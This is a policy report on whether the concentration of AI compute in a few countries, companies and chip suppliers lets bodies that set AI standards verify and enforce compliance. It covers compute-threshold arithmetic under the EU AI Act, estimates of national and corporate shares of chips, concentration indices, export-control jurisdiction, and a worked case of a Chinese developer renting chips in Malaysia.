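# When concentrated computing power makes AI standards verifiable

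## What verifying an AI standard involves, and why compute is used for it

An artificial intelligence (AI) standard sets requirements for the companies or states that develop and run AI systems, such as reporting large projects or testing a system before releasing it. Verification means establishing, from evidence the verifier can trust, whether a party has done what it claims. Software offers little such evidence because anyone with a copy can run it in secret. The computing power used for AI, or compute, is easier to track because it comes from physical machines. A few countries host most of the large installations, a few companies own them, and a few suppliers make their chips.

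This report examines the claim that because large-scale compute is so concentrated, a body that sets AI standards can check who complies and have the standard enforced. *Verification of Frontier AI*, by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, makes the more modest claim that concentration reduces the number of players who would need to agree to a verification system. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, and only a small number of companies have the compute to develop the most capable models. The Board's claim is plausible, but those players may still refuse, and even if they agree to inspection, the inspectors may not learn anything relevant to the standard.

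For the full claim to hold, five conditions must hold together:

1. Someone has authority over the machines, by law or by contract, and can oblige their operators to admit a verifier or hand over records.
2. The inventory is complete, so that no facility large enough to matter escapes the verifier's notice.
3. The verifier can see enough of what the machines do to tell one activity from another.
4. What the machines do bears on what the standard requires.
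5. Someone is willing and able to apply a penalty or a reward.

Concentration helps most with authority and inventory, since it leaves fewer governments to persuade and fewer sites to find. It does almost nothing to help connect the machines to the standard. Running every chatbot in the same country, for example, would not make it any easier to tell from electricity use whether they follow a rule about honesty. Concentration can also make penalties harder to enforce, because a government that hosts a large share of the world's compute is well placed to turn inspectors away.

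A scheme described by the UN Scientific Advisory Board shows how the conditions depend on one another. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips would confirm the notification before granting access. Losing access to the chips would be the penalty for failing to notify. The scheme would work only if every large rental company took part, in every country where a developer might rent. It also would not cover developers that own their data centers, because no rental company would be involved to check for the notification.

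### Chips, clusters and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor built for AI workloads, such as Nvidia's H100, Google's TPU or Huawei's Ascend. Engineers connect thousands of these chips into a cluster that works as a single system, and house it in a data center, an industrial building with enough power and cooling to run it. The cluster may be used for training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers (its parameters) to fit a large body of data, or for inference, in which the finished model responds to users. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that one copy of a trained model may need only a few dozen chips, although inference for all users together takes up most AI compute. Training a leading model is therefore more conspicuous than running a copy of it, and much of the thinking about verification starts with training.

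A FLOP, the unit used to measure compute, is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Analysts measure a training run by its total FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. To compare fleets of different chips, they convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same rated performance. An H100 has a peak rating of 989 trillion FLOP per second, so an older chip rated at 300 trillion counts as about 0.3 H100e.

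The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for getting from hardware to total computation: C = N × L × H × U. Here N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the utilisation, meaning the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach on average. Take 10,000 H100s running for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, at an assumed utilisation of 50%:

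10,000 × 7,776,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The 50% utilisation figure is the one the Commission uses in its examples. At 30% utilisation, the same chips would perform 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP over the same 90 days. An outsider might be able to count the chips and work out when the run started and ended, but the utilisation figure normally comes from the operator's own records.

A second method estimates training compute from facts about the model. For some large language models, training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (the fragments of text on which the model trains). The Commission gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A verifier with the inputs for both methods could compare the two totals, but a developer can keep the parameter and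 token counts secret.

### Four kinds of standard

Some standards rest on a compute threshold, an amount of computation or capacity above which a rule applies. The best-known example is Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act. In the European Commission's consolidated text, a general-purpose model counts as having "high impact capabilities", and so as posing systemic risk, when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, unless its provider can rebut the presumption. The cluster in the calculation above would pass that threshold in about 23 days. Crossing it triggers a duty to report. A threshold could also serve as a ceiling. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) discusses a proposal for chips that would halt after a set number of operations.

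Other standards require certain practices. For example, providers of models above the EU threshold must evaluate them, protect them against intrusion and report serious incidents. Evidence of compliance comes mostly from test records, incident logs and staff testimony. A record of chip activity might show that some job ran when a safety test supposedly took place, but it would reveal little about whether the test was any good.

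A standard may instead require a property of the model itself, such as refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent. The verifier then needs access to the model to test it. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, techniques for examining a model's inner workings directly are not yet good enough to verify them to another party.

Lastly, some rules restrict how AI is used, such as a ban on letting an AI system select military targets. These rules are hard to verify by monitoring data centers, because the same model on the same chips can serve a permitted customer and a forbidden one within the same minute. If the model's parameters leak or its developer publishes them, copies can also run on hardware that no inventory would include.

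The AI Act mixes these kinds in a single law. Its 10^25 threshold for training compute determines which providers come under the stricter duties, but those duties are largely practices. Even a perfect measurement of training compute would therefore not show whether those providers comply.

### Writing, certifying, verifying and enforcing

Most standard-setting bodies have less power than their name suggests. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), for example, publishes AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), but external certification bodies, not ISO, examine companies and issue certificates. ISO does not approve the certifiers either. Its *How to verify an accredited certification* assigns that task to national accreditation bodies.

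European standards have more legal force, but the bodies that write them have no more inspectors. CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standardization, draft "harmonised standards" at the Commission's request. CEN and CENELEC explain that a company following such a standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, and that either the company or a conformity assessment body can use the standard to demonstrate compliance. Before an AI Act standard carries that presumption, the Commission reviews it and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The work is still at an early stage. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* dates the adoption of EN 18286, on quality management, to 12 July 2026, and a 2026 overview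 from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité still lists the standard on AI risk management as under development.

Verification between rivals requires evidence that a party intent on deception could not easily have forged or withheld. Certification sometimes comes close to this, but the company being certified invites the audit and chooses the auditor. A certifier who audits a company's management system learns whether the company has the procedures that the standard describes and, at best, whether staff follow them. Enforcement is a further step that requires the power to fine a company, close a market to it or cut off its chips, and ISO, CEN and CENELEC have none of these powers.

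The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models, but it has no independent measurement of the training compute that triggers the stricter duties. Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that it will. The Commission may also designate an unreported model as posing systemic risk, but it must first learn about the model from another source.

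The reported figure is also an estimate. The European Commission lets providers choose their own method, as long as the result is accurate to within 30% in their best judgement. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith might actually have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold but within the permitted error.

A meter on the cluster would not be enough either, because the legal total is not the same as the number of operations performed. Providers should count the compute that generated private synthetic training data, including any data they threw away. They need not count safety evaluations, failed experiments whose results they discarded, or the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs they used to teach a smaller one. A verifier would have to know what each job was for to tell whether it counts.

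Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on self-reported compute, and that none has an independent technical means of confirming that the figures are accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant training run. The American reporting rules no longer apply, because they came from Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which a later order revoked in January 2025. The British AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board accepts self-reporting as a possible starting point, but not as a substitute for outside checks.

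### Why compute

Many proposals start with compute, even though compute figures are hard to confirm, because the alternatives look worse. AI development also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, but data and algorithms are easy to copy, and regulators cannot measure talent. Sastry and colleagues give four properties that set compute apart, and most later work on the subject repeats them.

Large concentrations of compute are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, for example, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and a facility on that scale needs land, permits and a grid connection. The same paper acknowledges that an owner could put such a facility underground or inside another industrial site. It also notes that finding a data center does not reveal which models it trains or hosts, and that most data centers do a good deal of work unrelated to AI.

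Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Governments cannot control ideas this way. In the 1970s, the United States tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Because the power to exclude belongs to whoever holds the chip, a standard-setting body gains it only when an owner or a government agrees to act on the body's behalf.

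Compute is also quantifiable, since chips can be counted and have known speeds, memory and communication bandwidth. Sastry and colleagues distinguish hardware capacity from the computation that went into a particular model, and acknowledge that methods for measuring the model's total are not fully standardized. A chip count gives an upper bound on how much computation an operator could have done in a given period, but not the 10^25 figure or any other total for a single model.

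All three properties apply to large systems, but smaller ones can also be highly capable. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which reached superhuman performance at predicting protein shapes with fewer than 10^23 operations. A dangerous specialised model of that size would fall far below any threshold aimed at the largest developers.

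The remaining property is a concentrated supply chain. TSMC fabricates most of the advanced chips and depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-center graphics processors, the dominant type of AI chip, according to figures from early 2024 or before. New suppliers cannot enter quickly, since the lithography machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

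This is a claim about suppliers, and people easily confuse it with the claim that a few countries hold most of the world's compute. The UN Board goes from discussing the companies that have compute to the company that makes the chips within two sentences. Either kind of concentration can exist without the other. Suppose one factory made every AI chip and sold them evenly to a hundred countries. A verifier could count the chips as they left the factory, and the factory's government could threaten to stop deliveries, but inspecting the chips in use would require the consent of a hundred governments. Now suppose two countries held all the compute and each made its own chips. An agreement between them would be enough to open every data center to inspection, but if either country refused to sign, no outside supplier could provide a count of its chips or threaten to withhold the next shipment.

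## How concentrated AI compute is, and how this is measured

A country's share of the world's AI compute can mean the chips located there, the chips its companies own, the computation its developers use, or the stages of chip production it controls. The same chip can count towards a different country under each measure. Oracle, an American company, has a site in Batam, Indonesia, which ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* lists among the overseas data centers whose tenants are probably Chinese. If the site uses Nvidia chips, they are Indonesian by location, American by ownership and design, Taiwanese by manufacture and probably Chinese by use. A verifier would have to ask Indonesia for access to the building, but would do better to ask Oracle who rents the chips.

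Most public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development. It measures the location of AI compute in two ways. Its cluster dataset, introduced in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), lists individual installations and the chips in each. A newer explorer, summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records to estimate where chips ended up, and adds the chips China makes for itself. *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity*, from the market research firm Synergy Research Group, uses a broader measure, the total electrical capacity of data centers run by hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet companies).

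Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owns AI chips by dividing estimated chip sales among buyers, using company disclosures and analysts' estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates who uses them, partly from the power capacity that developers disclose, but it covers only five developers, all American. The median estimates for these five add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Google's 5 million H100e made up roughly 25% of the world total at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 20 million. The five developers therefore used around 30% of the total.

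For production, MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* names the dominant suppliers at each stage.

| What the share measures | Latest figure | Date | Source | Method | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location, by known clusters | US about 75%, China 15% | May 2025 | Epoch AI | List of individual clusters | 10–20% of global cluster performance |
| Location, by deliveries | US 72%, China about 10% | Deliveries since 2022, published October 2026 | Epoch AI | Customs records and domestic production | Worldwide estimate, including chips made in China |
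| Location, by electrical capacity | US 55% | Third quarter of 2025 | Synergy Research Group | Megawatts of computing equipment | Hyperscale data centers, for all kinds of computing |
| Ownership | Five US companies 71%, Chinese companies just over 5% | End of 2025 | Epoch AI | Chip sales divided among buyers | Five chip designers; smuggled chips excluded |
| Use | Five US developers about 30% | December 2025 | Epoch AI | Power disclosures, filings, site analysis | No national totals; percentage calculated from medians |
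| Production | TSMC about 90% of advanced chips; ASML all EUV lithography machines | Undated | MacroPolo | Dominant suppliers by stage | Design software to packaging |

### Why the figures differ

Synergy's 55% is probably so far below Epoch's figures because it includes non-AI computing. A megawatt that runs a search engine or an online shop counts as much as a megawatt of new AI chips, and Europe and China have many ordinary data centers. An earlier count, Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136; Average Size Increases*, put the American share at 54% at the end of 2024 and the European and Chinese shares at roughly 15% each.

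Epoch's two location figures for the United States, 75% and 72%, support each other less than their closeness suggests. Epoch estimates in its documentation that the cluster data cover 10 to 20% of global performance, according to Tech Jack Solutions' technology brief *Epoch AI*. At 20% coverage, the American clusters on the list would amount to 15% of the world's total and the Chinese ones to 3%. The remaining 80% could in principle be anywhere. The listed shares hold for the world only if the clusters Epoch missed are distributed like the ones it found, and there is reason to doubt this for China. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the same data, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because China discloses so little about its computing infrastructure.

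The customs-based estimate and the cluster list also cover different periods. The investment newsletter Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* breaks the customs-based estimate down by year: the United States received 60 to 63% of new computing power each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. If Epoch had stopped counting deliveries in May 2025, when it took the cluster snapshot, the American share would have been between 60% and 72%. The cluster list therefore seems to have overstated the American share at the time, perhaps because American companies announce their data centers more openly.

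Chinese companies own just over 5% of the chips in Epoch's ownership data, while China received about 10% by the customs method. Smuggling may explain part of the gap, because the ownership data exclude smuggled chips. Adding Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 H100e in smuggled chips would raise the Chinese share to between 8% and 9%. The two figures also cover different periods, so they need not match exactly.

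The 71% owned by five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) and the 72% located in the United States are similar mostly by coincidence. Those companies keep some of their chips abroad, and other owners have chips in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not track location. It also assigns ownership without strict legal criteria, and some of the chips it lists under a technology company may belong partly to a data center developer or outside investors. A verifier who needs the legal owner's consent could not rely on this dataset to identify that owner.

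Ownership and use differ even more. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 but owned very little of it, because it rents from companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. Chinese developers also rent, often abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that chips accessed remotely made up about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, and even a perfect inventory of Chinese territory would miss them. The newsletter had put the share at more than a third in April, before it rebuilt its model, and it describes its numbers as illustrative. A separate estimate is close to the lower figure. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates China's compute at 4.6 million H100e in 2026, including about 1 million through foreign clouds.

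### The trouble with H100-equivalents

All of the chip-based estimates of computing power are in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases the conversion on each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second, so a million of Google's TPUv7s, which perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100e. (The 989 trillion FLOP per second used earlier is the H100's rating for 16-bit numbers. The choice usually makes little difference to the conversion, since most chips run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long.)

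Peak speed poorly predicts how well a chip does some kinds of work. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the United States tightened its export rules, giving it little arithmetic power but a lot of memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip fetches data from memory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought 1,495,352 H20s, which convert to only 223,658 H100e. Yet the H20 is arguably better than an H100 at inference (running a trained model), which is often limited by memory bandwidth rather than arithmetic speed. A standard for inference rather than training would need a different unit, and China's share would probably be larger when measured that way.

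Counting physical chips gives different national shares than measuring computing power. Banyan Hill reports that China received 18% of the world's AI chips by number but less than 10% of the computing power. The number of chips matters for inspections because an inspector who has to match serial numbers to machines needs as long to check a slow chip as a fast one.

The totals are also uncertain. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in the sales data span a factor of about two. Epoch counts chips when they are delivered, which can be weeks or months before anyone switches them on, and does not subtract retired chips.

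### Planned sites in rankings

Epoch AI's cluster dataset includes sites that do not exist yet, some of them very large. It lists the second phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi at 20 million H100e, about as much as the whole world had in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI marks the site as planned for 2030 and calls the figure "a very rough estimate", based on the stated power capacity and the completion year. The dataset also lists a planned Saudi data center at Neom at 5.1 million H100e, roughly as much as Google had in total at the end of 2025, but its developer expects to open only a much smaller first phase in 2028.

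Sorting the full list by size would make the United Arab Emirates (UAE) appear to rival the United States. Adding up a country's entries can also count the same capacity twice, because entries can overlap. For example, the second phase of Stargate UAE, a project linked to OpenAI, has its own entry of 2.5 million H100e even though it belongs to the same 5-gigawatt campus. The dataset records each site's status and how certain Epoch is about it. One American entry, a rumoured Meta campus, is also listed at 20 million H100e, with its certainty given as "Unlikely".

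The Federal Reserve charts planned clusters separately from existing ones and leaves China out of the chart of plans because too little is known about Chinese projects. A ranking of future capacity therefore favours countries whose developers announce their plans. It can help a verifier decide where to look next year, but it doesn't measure how many machines there are to inspect now.

### Concentration by production stage

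Making a chip takes many companies. *Five quick takeaways on the chip supply chain*, from Georgetown University's ETO project, refers to 274 of them across North America, Europe and East Asia. At a few stages, however, buyers have almost no choice of supplier. One is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses ASML's machines to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes the later stages. TSMC makes the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stores data in stacked chips and feeds it to the logic dies at high speed. TSMC then mounts the logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a process called advanced packaging. A chip designer who lost access to TSMC would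 have to replace it for both the logic dies and the packaging.

These stages differ in how closely they are tied to AI. The four leading American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, because phones and personal computers also use them. By late 2025 the same four took 80–85% of TSMC's main type of advanced packaging and nearly all HBM. A shipment of HBM is therefore much stronger evidence that someone is building AI chips than a shipment of logic wafers is.

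Nvidia has a large lead in chip design, but the share of over 90% given earlier overstates it because that figure covers only data-center graphics processors, which exclude Google's TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns TPUs equivalent to almost 4 million H100e, close to a fifth of the world's stock. TPU production is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts shipments at about 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter. A rule that bound only Nvidia would miss these chips, but one that bound all American designers would cover nearly all AI chips. *Globalna AI računalna središta*, an article in the Croatian magazine Mreža about research at the University of Oxford, reports that more than 95% of AI accelerators come from American companies. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese designer, will produce less than 4% as much computing power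 as Nvidia in 2026.

AI compute is largely produced and hosted in different countries. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea each have companies that are essential to the industry, but all countries other than the United States and China together host 18% of the compute, according to the customs-based estimate.

The bottleneck also moves from one stage to another. Packaging was the tightest stage in late 2024 and early 2025, until TSMC expanded its packaging capacity. HBM then became the tightest stage. Epoch AI expects the HBM shortage to last through 2027, and expects logic wafers to become a more serious constraint as new chips compete with other products for the most advanced factories.

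### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists often sum up concentration in a single number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). It is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index reaches 10,000 when one party holds all the compute and approaches zero when many parties each hold a tiny share. Squaring makes large shares dominate the total. Under the customs-based estimate, the United States contributes 72² = 5,184 and China 10² = 100, for a total of 5,284 before other parties are counted.

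The remaining 18% adds very little. It would add 18² = 324, for a total of 5,608, if one country had all of it, and almost nothing if it were split among many countries with tiny shares. The Oxford research found AI data centers in only 33 countries. Dividing the 18% equally among the 31 other than the United States and China adds 324 ÷ 31, or about 10, for a total of 5,294. Compute is therefore somewhat more concentrated than if two countries had 50% each, which would give a total of 5,000.

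The result depends heavily on who counts as one party. If each company does, Google's 25% share contributes 625 to the index. The other four American hyperscalers together hold 46%, which contributes at least 529 (the value if they are equal in size). The index is therefore at least about 1,150, and the smaller owners add a little more. If the American government could direct all five companies, it would make sense to count them as one party with 71%, which alone would contribute 5,041. Whether the government has that power is a legal question, which the index doesn't measure.

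Even a well-chosen concentration index does not measure whether inspectors can enter data centers. The index would be 5,284 whether the United States admitted inspectors to all of its data centers or none of them. It would also be the same if the American and Chinese shares were swapped, although a verifier would then have to deal with a different government and have far fewer public records to work from.

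The index is also a poor measure of whether a buyer can replace a supplier. Epoch AI describes all three HBM makers as effectively sold out, and during a shortage each may be as hard to replace as a monopolist. If demand fell, a customer cut off by one could more easily turn to the other two. If the three were equally large, the index would be about 3,333 in both cases, far below the 10,000 of a monopoly.

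The most serious omission for verification is the size of the smallest cluster that matters. The 10,000 H100s in the earlier example could pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days, but they are only 0.05% of a world stock of 20 million and would add 0.0025 points to the index. At the same utilisation, 100 H100s could perform 10^23 FLOP in those 23 days, more than AlphaFold 2 needed. National shares are therefore of some use to a body concerned with the largest training runs, but almost none to one concerned with specialised biological models, because the compute needed to train those models is far smaller than the rounding error in the shares.

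### Whether compute is becoming more concentrated

The stock of AI chips is growing so fast that any share of it mainly reflects recent purchases. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. With steady 2.5-fold growth, the stock a year ago would have been 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%, of today's, so a national inventory that was complete then would now miss more than half of the compute.

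Because recent deliveries make up so much of total compute, the rising American share of new chips soon raises the American share of the total. The United States would contribute 3,600 points to an index of the year's deliveries if it received 60% of new compute, and 6,084 points at the 78% it received in the first half of 2026. Synergy's broader measure is also rising, but slowly, from 52% to 55% in three years.

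Ownership has also become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers held 63% of the world's AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, while the Chinese share fell. Ownership could become less concentrated if developers that now rent compute start to buy it. Anthropic planned to purchase a large number of TPUs in 2026. It has received most of its compute from Google and Amazon, so the purchase would spread ownership over more companies without changing who uses the chips.

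The largest data centers are growing faster than the world's total AI compute. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was 80,000 H100e. Newly added capacity worldwide doubles about every nine months. If both trends continue, the largest data center will hold a growing share of the world's compute, and inspectors will be able to cover more of that compute in a single visit.

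Construction in the Gulf and Asia is countering these trends, but only slightly so far. Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026) lists Johor in Malaysia, Jakarta and Shanghai among the fastest-growing locations. But of the twenty largest locations, which hold 60% of hyperscale capacity, the number outside the United States has fallen from seven to five in two years. Synergy's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026) reports almost 1,500 large data centers in the worldwide pipeline, nearly half of them in the United States, and forecasts that the country will keep well over half of all data center capacity for the next five years.

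Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* reports that the first batch of advanced American chips under a 2025 partnership reached the UAE in May 2026. The arrangement allowed imports of up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, or about 1.3 million H100e if all are GB200s. If a world stock of 20 million H100e grew 2.5-fold in a year, it would gain 30 million, and the full quota would be about 4% of that gain. The UAE could end up with more, since its government, the Emirati company G42 and American companies operating there no longer need licences for such chips.

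Even these small shares represent large facilities. ChinaTalk calculates from Epoch's data that the Johor and Batam sites with probable Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026. That is only a few percent of the world's compute, but it is seventy times as large as the cluster that could pass the EU threshold in 23 days.

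## Which governments have authority over the machines

A government can have authority over a data center because the building is on its territory, one of its companies runs it, or one of its companies supplied the chips. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and colleagues at the University of Oxford treat these as three levels of compute sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the computing power it relies on. A country can be sovereign on one level and dependent on the others. If an American company runs a data center in Mumbai with American chips, India has authority over it only because it is on Indian territory.

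### Territory, operator and supplier

Under the territorial principle of international law, a state may regulate conduct inside its borders. The host state also controls the police, the courts and the electricity supply, so it can usually enforce what it orders, but it often has no AI law to enforce. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules for general-purpose models in places that have no leading developer of their own, including the EU. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and outside the EU none of the twenty jurisdictions required developers to have their models evaluated. These governments could still send a fire or tax inspector into a data center, but the inspector would probably have no legal basis for asking which models are trained there.

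The nationality principle lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. As Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) note in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, the United States and China both have laws that oblige their companies to give the government data on request, wherever they store it. Such an order goes to the company's headquarters, and the company can often obey without anyone travelling, by copying its logs or closing a customer's account. Inspections abroad are harder because officials may not exercise their powers on another state's territory without its consent. American inspectors, for example, could enter a data center in Frankfurt only if Germany agreed.

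A supplier's government can attach conditions to the export of a chip. In Richardson and colleagues' data, every AI project whose graphics processors they could identify used American designs, so U.S. export conditions can apply to many data centers that no American company runs. But the government usually loses control of a chip once the buyer has it.

The United States is trying to change that. In November, the US Commerce Department's export control bureau announced a rule on renting out advanced chips in third countries (BIS, 2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already in place, so a foreign data center needs an American licence to start renting large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company.

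The legal basis for restricting remote access to advanced AI chips is uncertain. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its powers, apparently because it thought its existing ones were insufficient.

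### How much foreign compute American companies run

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how much computing power the operator route covers. They searched public sources for data center projects in 193 countries and found 775 outside the United States, some built and some only planned. They recorded each operator's nationality where they could find it. Information about chips was public for few projects, so they used the announced investment as a stand-in for computing power.

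| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese companies, including in China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Chinese companies, outside China only | 6% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Domestic companies in other countries | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
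| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these tend to be the expensive ones and account for almost half of the investment. Chinese companies account for 5%, mostly in China, where they are subject to Chinese law anyway. Their projects abroad make up about 1% of the investment. The paper states that foreign companies operate about 53% of the total, but this seems to count Chinese companies in China as foreign. Without them, the figure would be about 49%.

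The largest gap in the data is the 36% of investment with no identified operator. American companies account for 48% of all investment if none of it belongs to them and 84% if all of it does. They account for about 75% of the investment with a known operator. Richardson and colleagues also expect they missed many Chinese projects, because China publishes little about them.

Investment is a rough measure of compute, since construction costs vary between countries and large buyers get discounts. The data end in the third quarter of 2024. The stock of AI chips grows so quickly that most of today's compute is newer than that, although the planned projects in the data cover some of it. "Operator" can mean either the company that runs the building or the one that sells cloud services from it. A company that only rents out floor space and electricity may know very little about what its customers'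 machines are doing.

Richardson and colleagues combine their result with Synergy Research Group's estimate that 54% of capacity is in the United States. American companies run 48% of the remaining 46%, so American jurisdiction could extend to 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48), or about 76% of the world's compute. But Synergy's figure includes ordinary computing. The customs-based estimate for AI chips is 72% in the United States and 18% outside both the United States and China. Applying the 56% share of AI investment to that 18%, and assuming no American operators in China, gives 0.72 + (0.18 × 0.56), or about 82%.

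Both results measure legal claims, which give a government control only if it can enforce them. Richardson and colleagues expect the United States would have to negotiate with host states before using its claims, as it has over access to data stored abroad. The operator route could also become less important. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump said in November he would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad. If he carried this out, more of the world's compute would be under American territorial authority, but foreign companies would run more of what was built elsewhere.

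### A Chinese developer in a Malaysian data center

Suppose an American cloud company runs a data center in Malaysia and rents 10,000 H100s there to a Chinese developer. A standard requires developers to report training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and someone suspects that this developer has carried out one without reporting it. Several parties could act, provided that their own laws or contracts gave them the power:

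| Who | Basis | Records | Inspection | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Territory | Can order them from the operator | Can send its own officials | Can close the site or cut its power |
| United States | Nationality of the operator and the chip supplier | Can order them from the operator's headquarters | Needs Malaysia's consent | Can order the operator to stop serving the customer |
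| China | Nationality of the customer | Can order them from the developer | Needs Malaysia's consent | Can order the developer to stop its own work |
| The operator | Possession of the site and contract | Has its own logs | Can admit visitors | Can suspend the account if the contract allows it |

Malaysia has the most direct control, but it may not have the records it needs. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the Malaysian trade minister said in November that data centers would have to disclose their graphics processor imports and electricity use. Those disclosures would show that the site was large enough for such a run, but not which customer used the chips or what for.

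The United States could find out more. American operators in Malaysia can import advanced chips without a licence if they report to the US government every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). But the rental would need a licence, because it is far above the new rule's limit of about 750 H100s per customer. The operator's billing records would show how many chips the developer rented and for how long. These figures would give only an upper limit on the size of a single training run.

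The developer is most likely to have a record of the actual size, and China is the government best placed to demand that record. China could also forbid the developer to give it to anyone else. The operator might face an American order to hand over its logs and a Malaysian order to keep them in the country. It would have to break one of the orders unless the two governments reached an agreement.

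If a Chinese company runs the site, the United States loses its authority over the operator and is left with only the export conditions on the chips. If the chips are also Huawei's, the chip supplier is not American either, and a verifier would have to turn to Malaysia or China.

### What an international body needs from a host state

An international body has no territory or companies of its own, so it cannot use any of these routes by itself. A state must first agree to inspections, then require the operators under its authority to cooperate and let the inspectors into the country. Companies can also invite evaluators by contract, as some do with the British AI Security Institute. But they can withdraw the invitation, and their governments can forbid them to share what the evaluators ask for.

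About 72% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so inspectors could reach most of it with American consent and at most 28% without it. American consent would also help inspectors get records from sites that American companies run abroad, but they would still need the host country's permission to visit those sites.

Computing power could instead be spread equally across twenty countries, each hosting 5%. If every government independently has a 50% chance of consenting, the average share open to inspection is 50% in both the concentrated and the equal case. In the concentrated case, there is a 50% chance that the United States consents and opens at least 72%. With twenty equal hosts, at least fourteen must consent to open 70%, and the chance of that is about 6%. The chance that less than 30% is open is also lower with twenty hosts, at about 2% compared with 50% in the concentrated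 case. In this calculation, concentration therefore makes the result depend almost entirely on one government's decision without improving the average.

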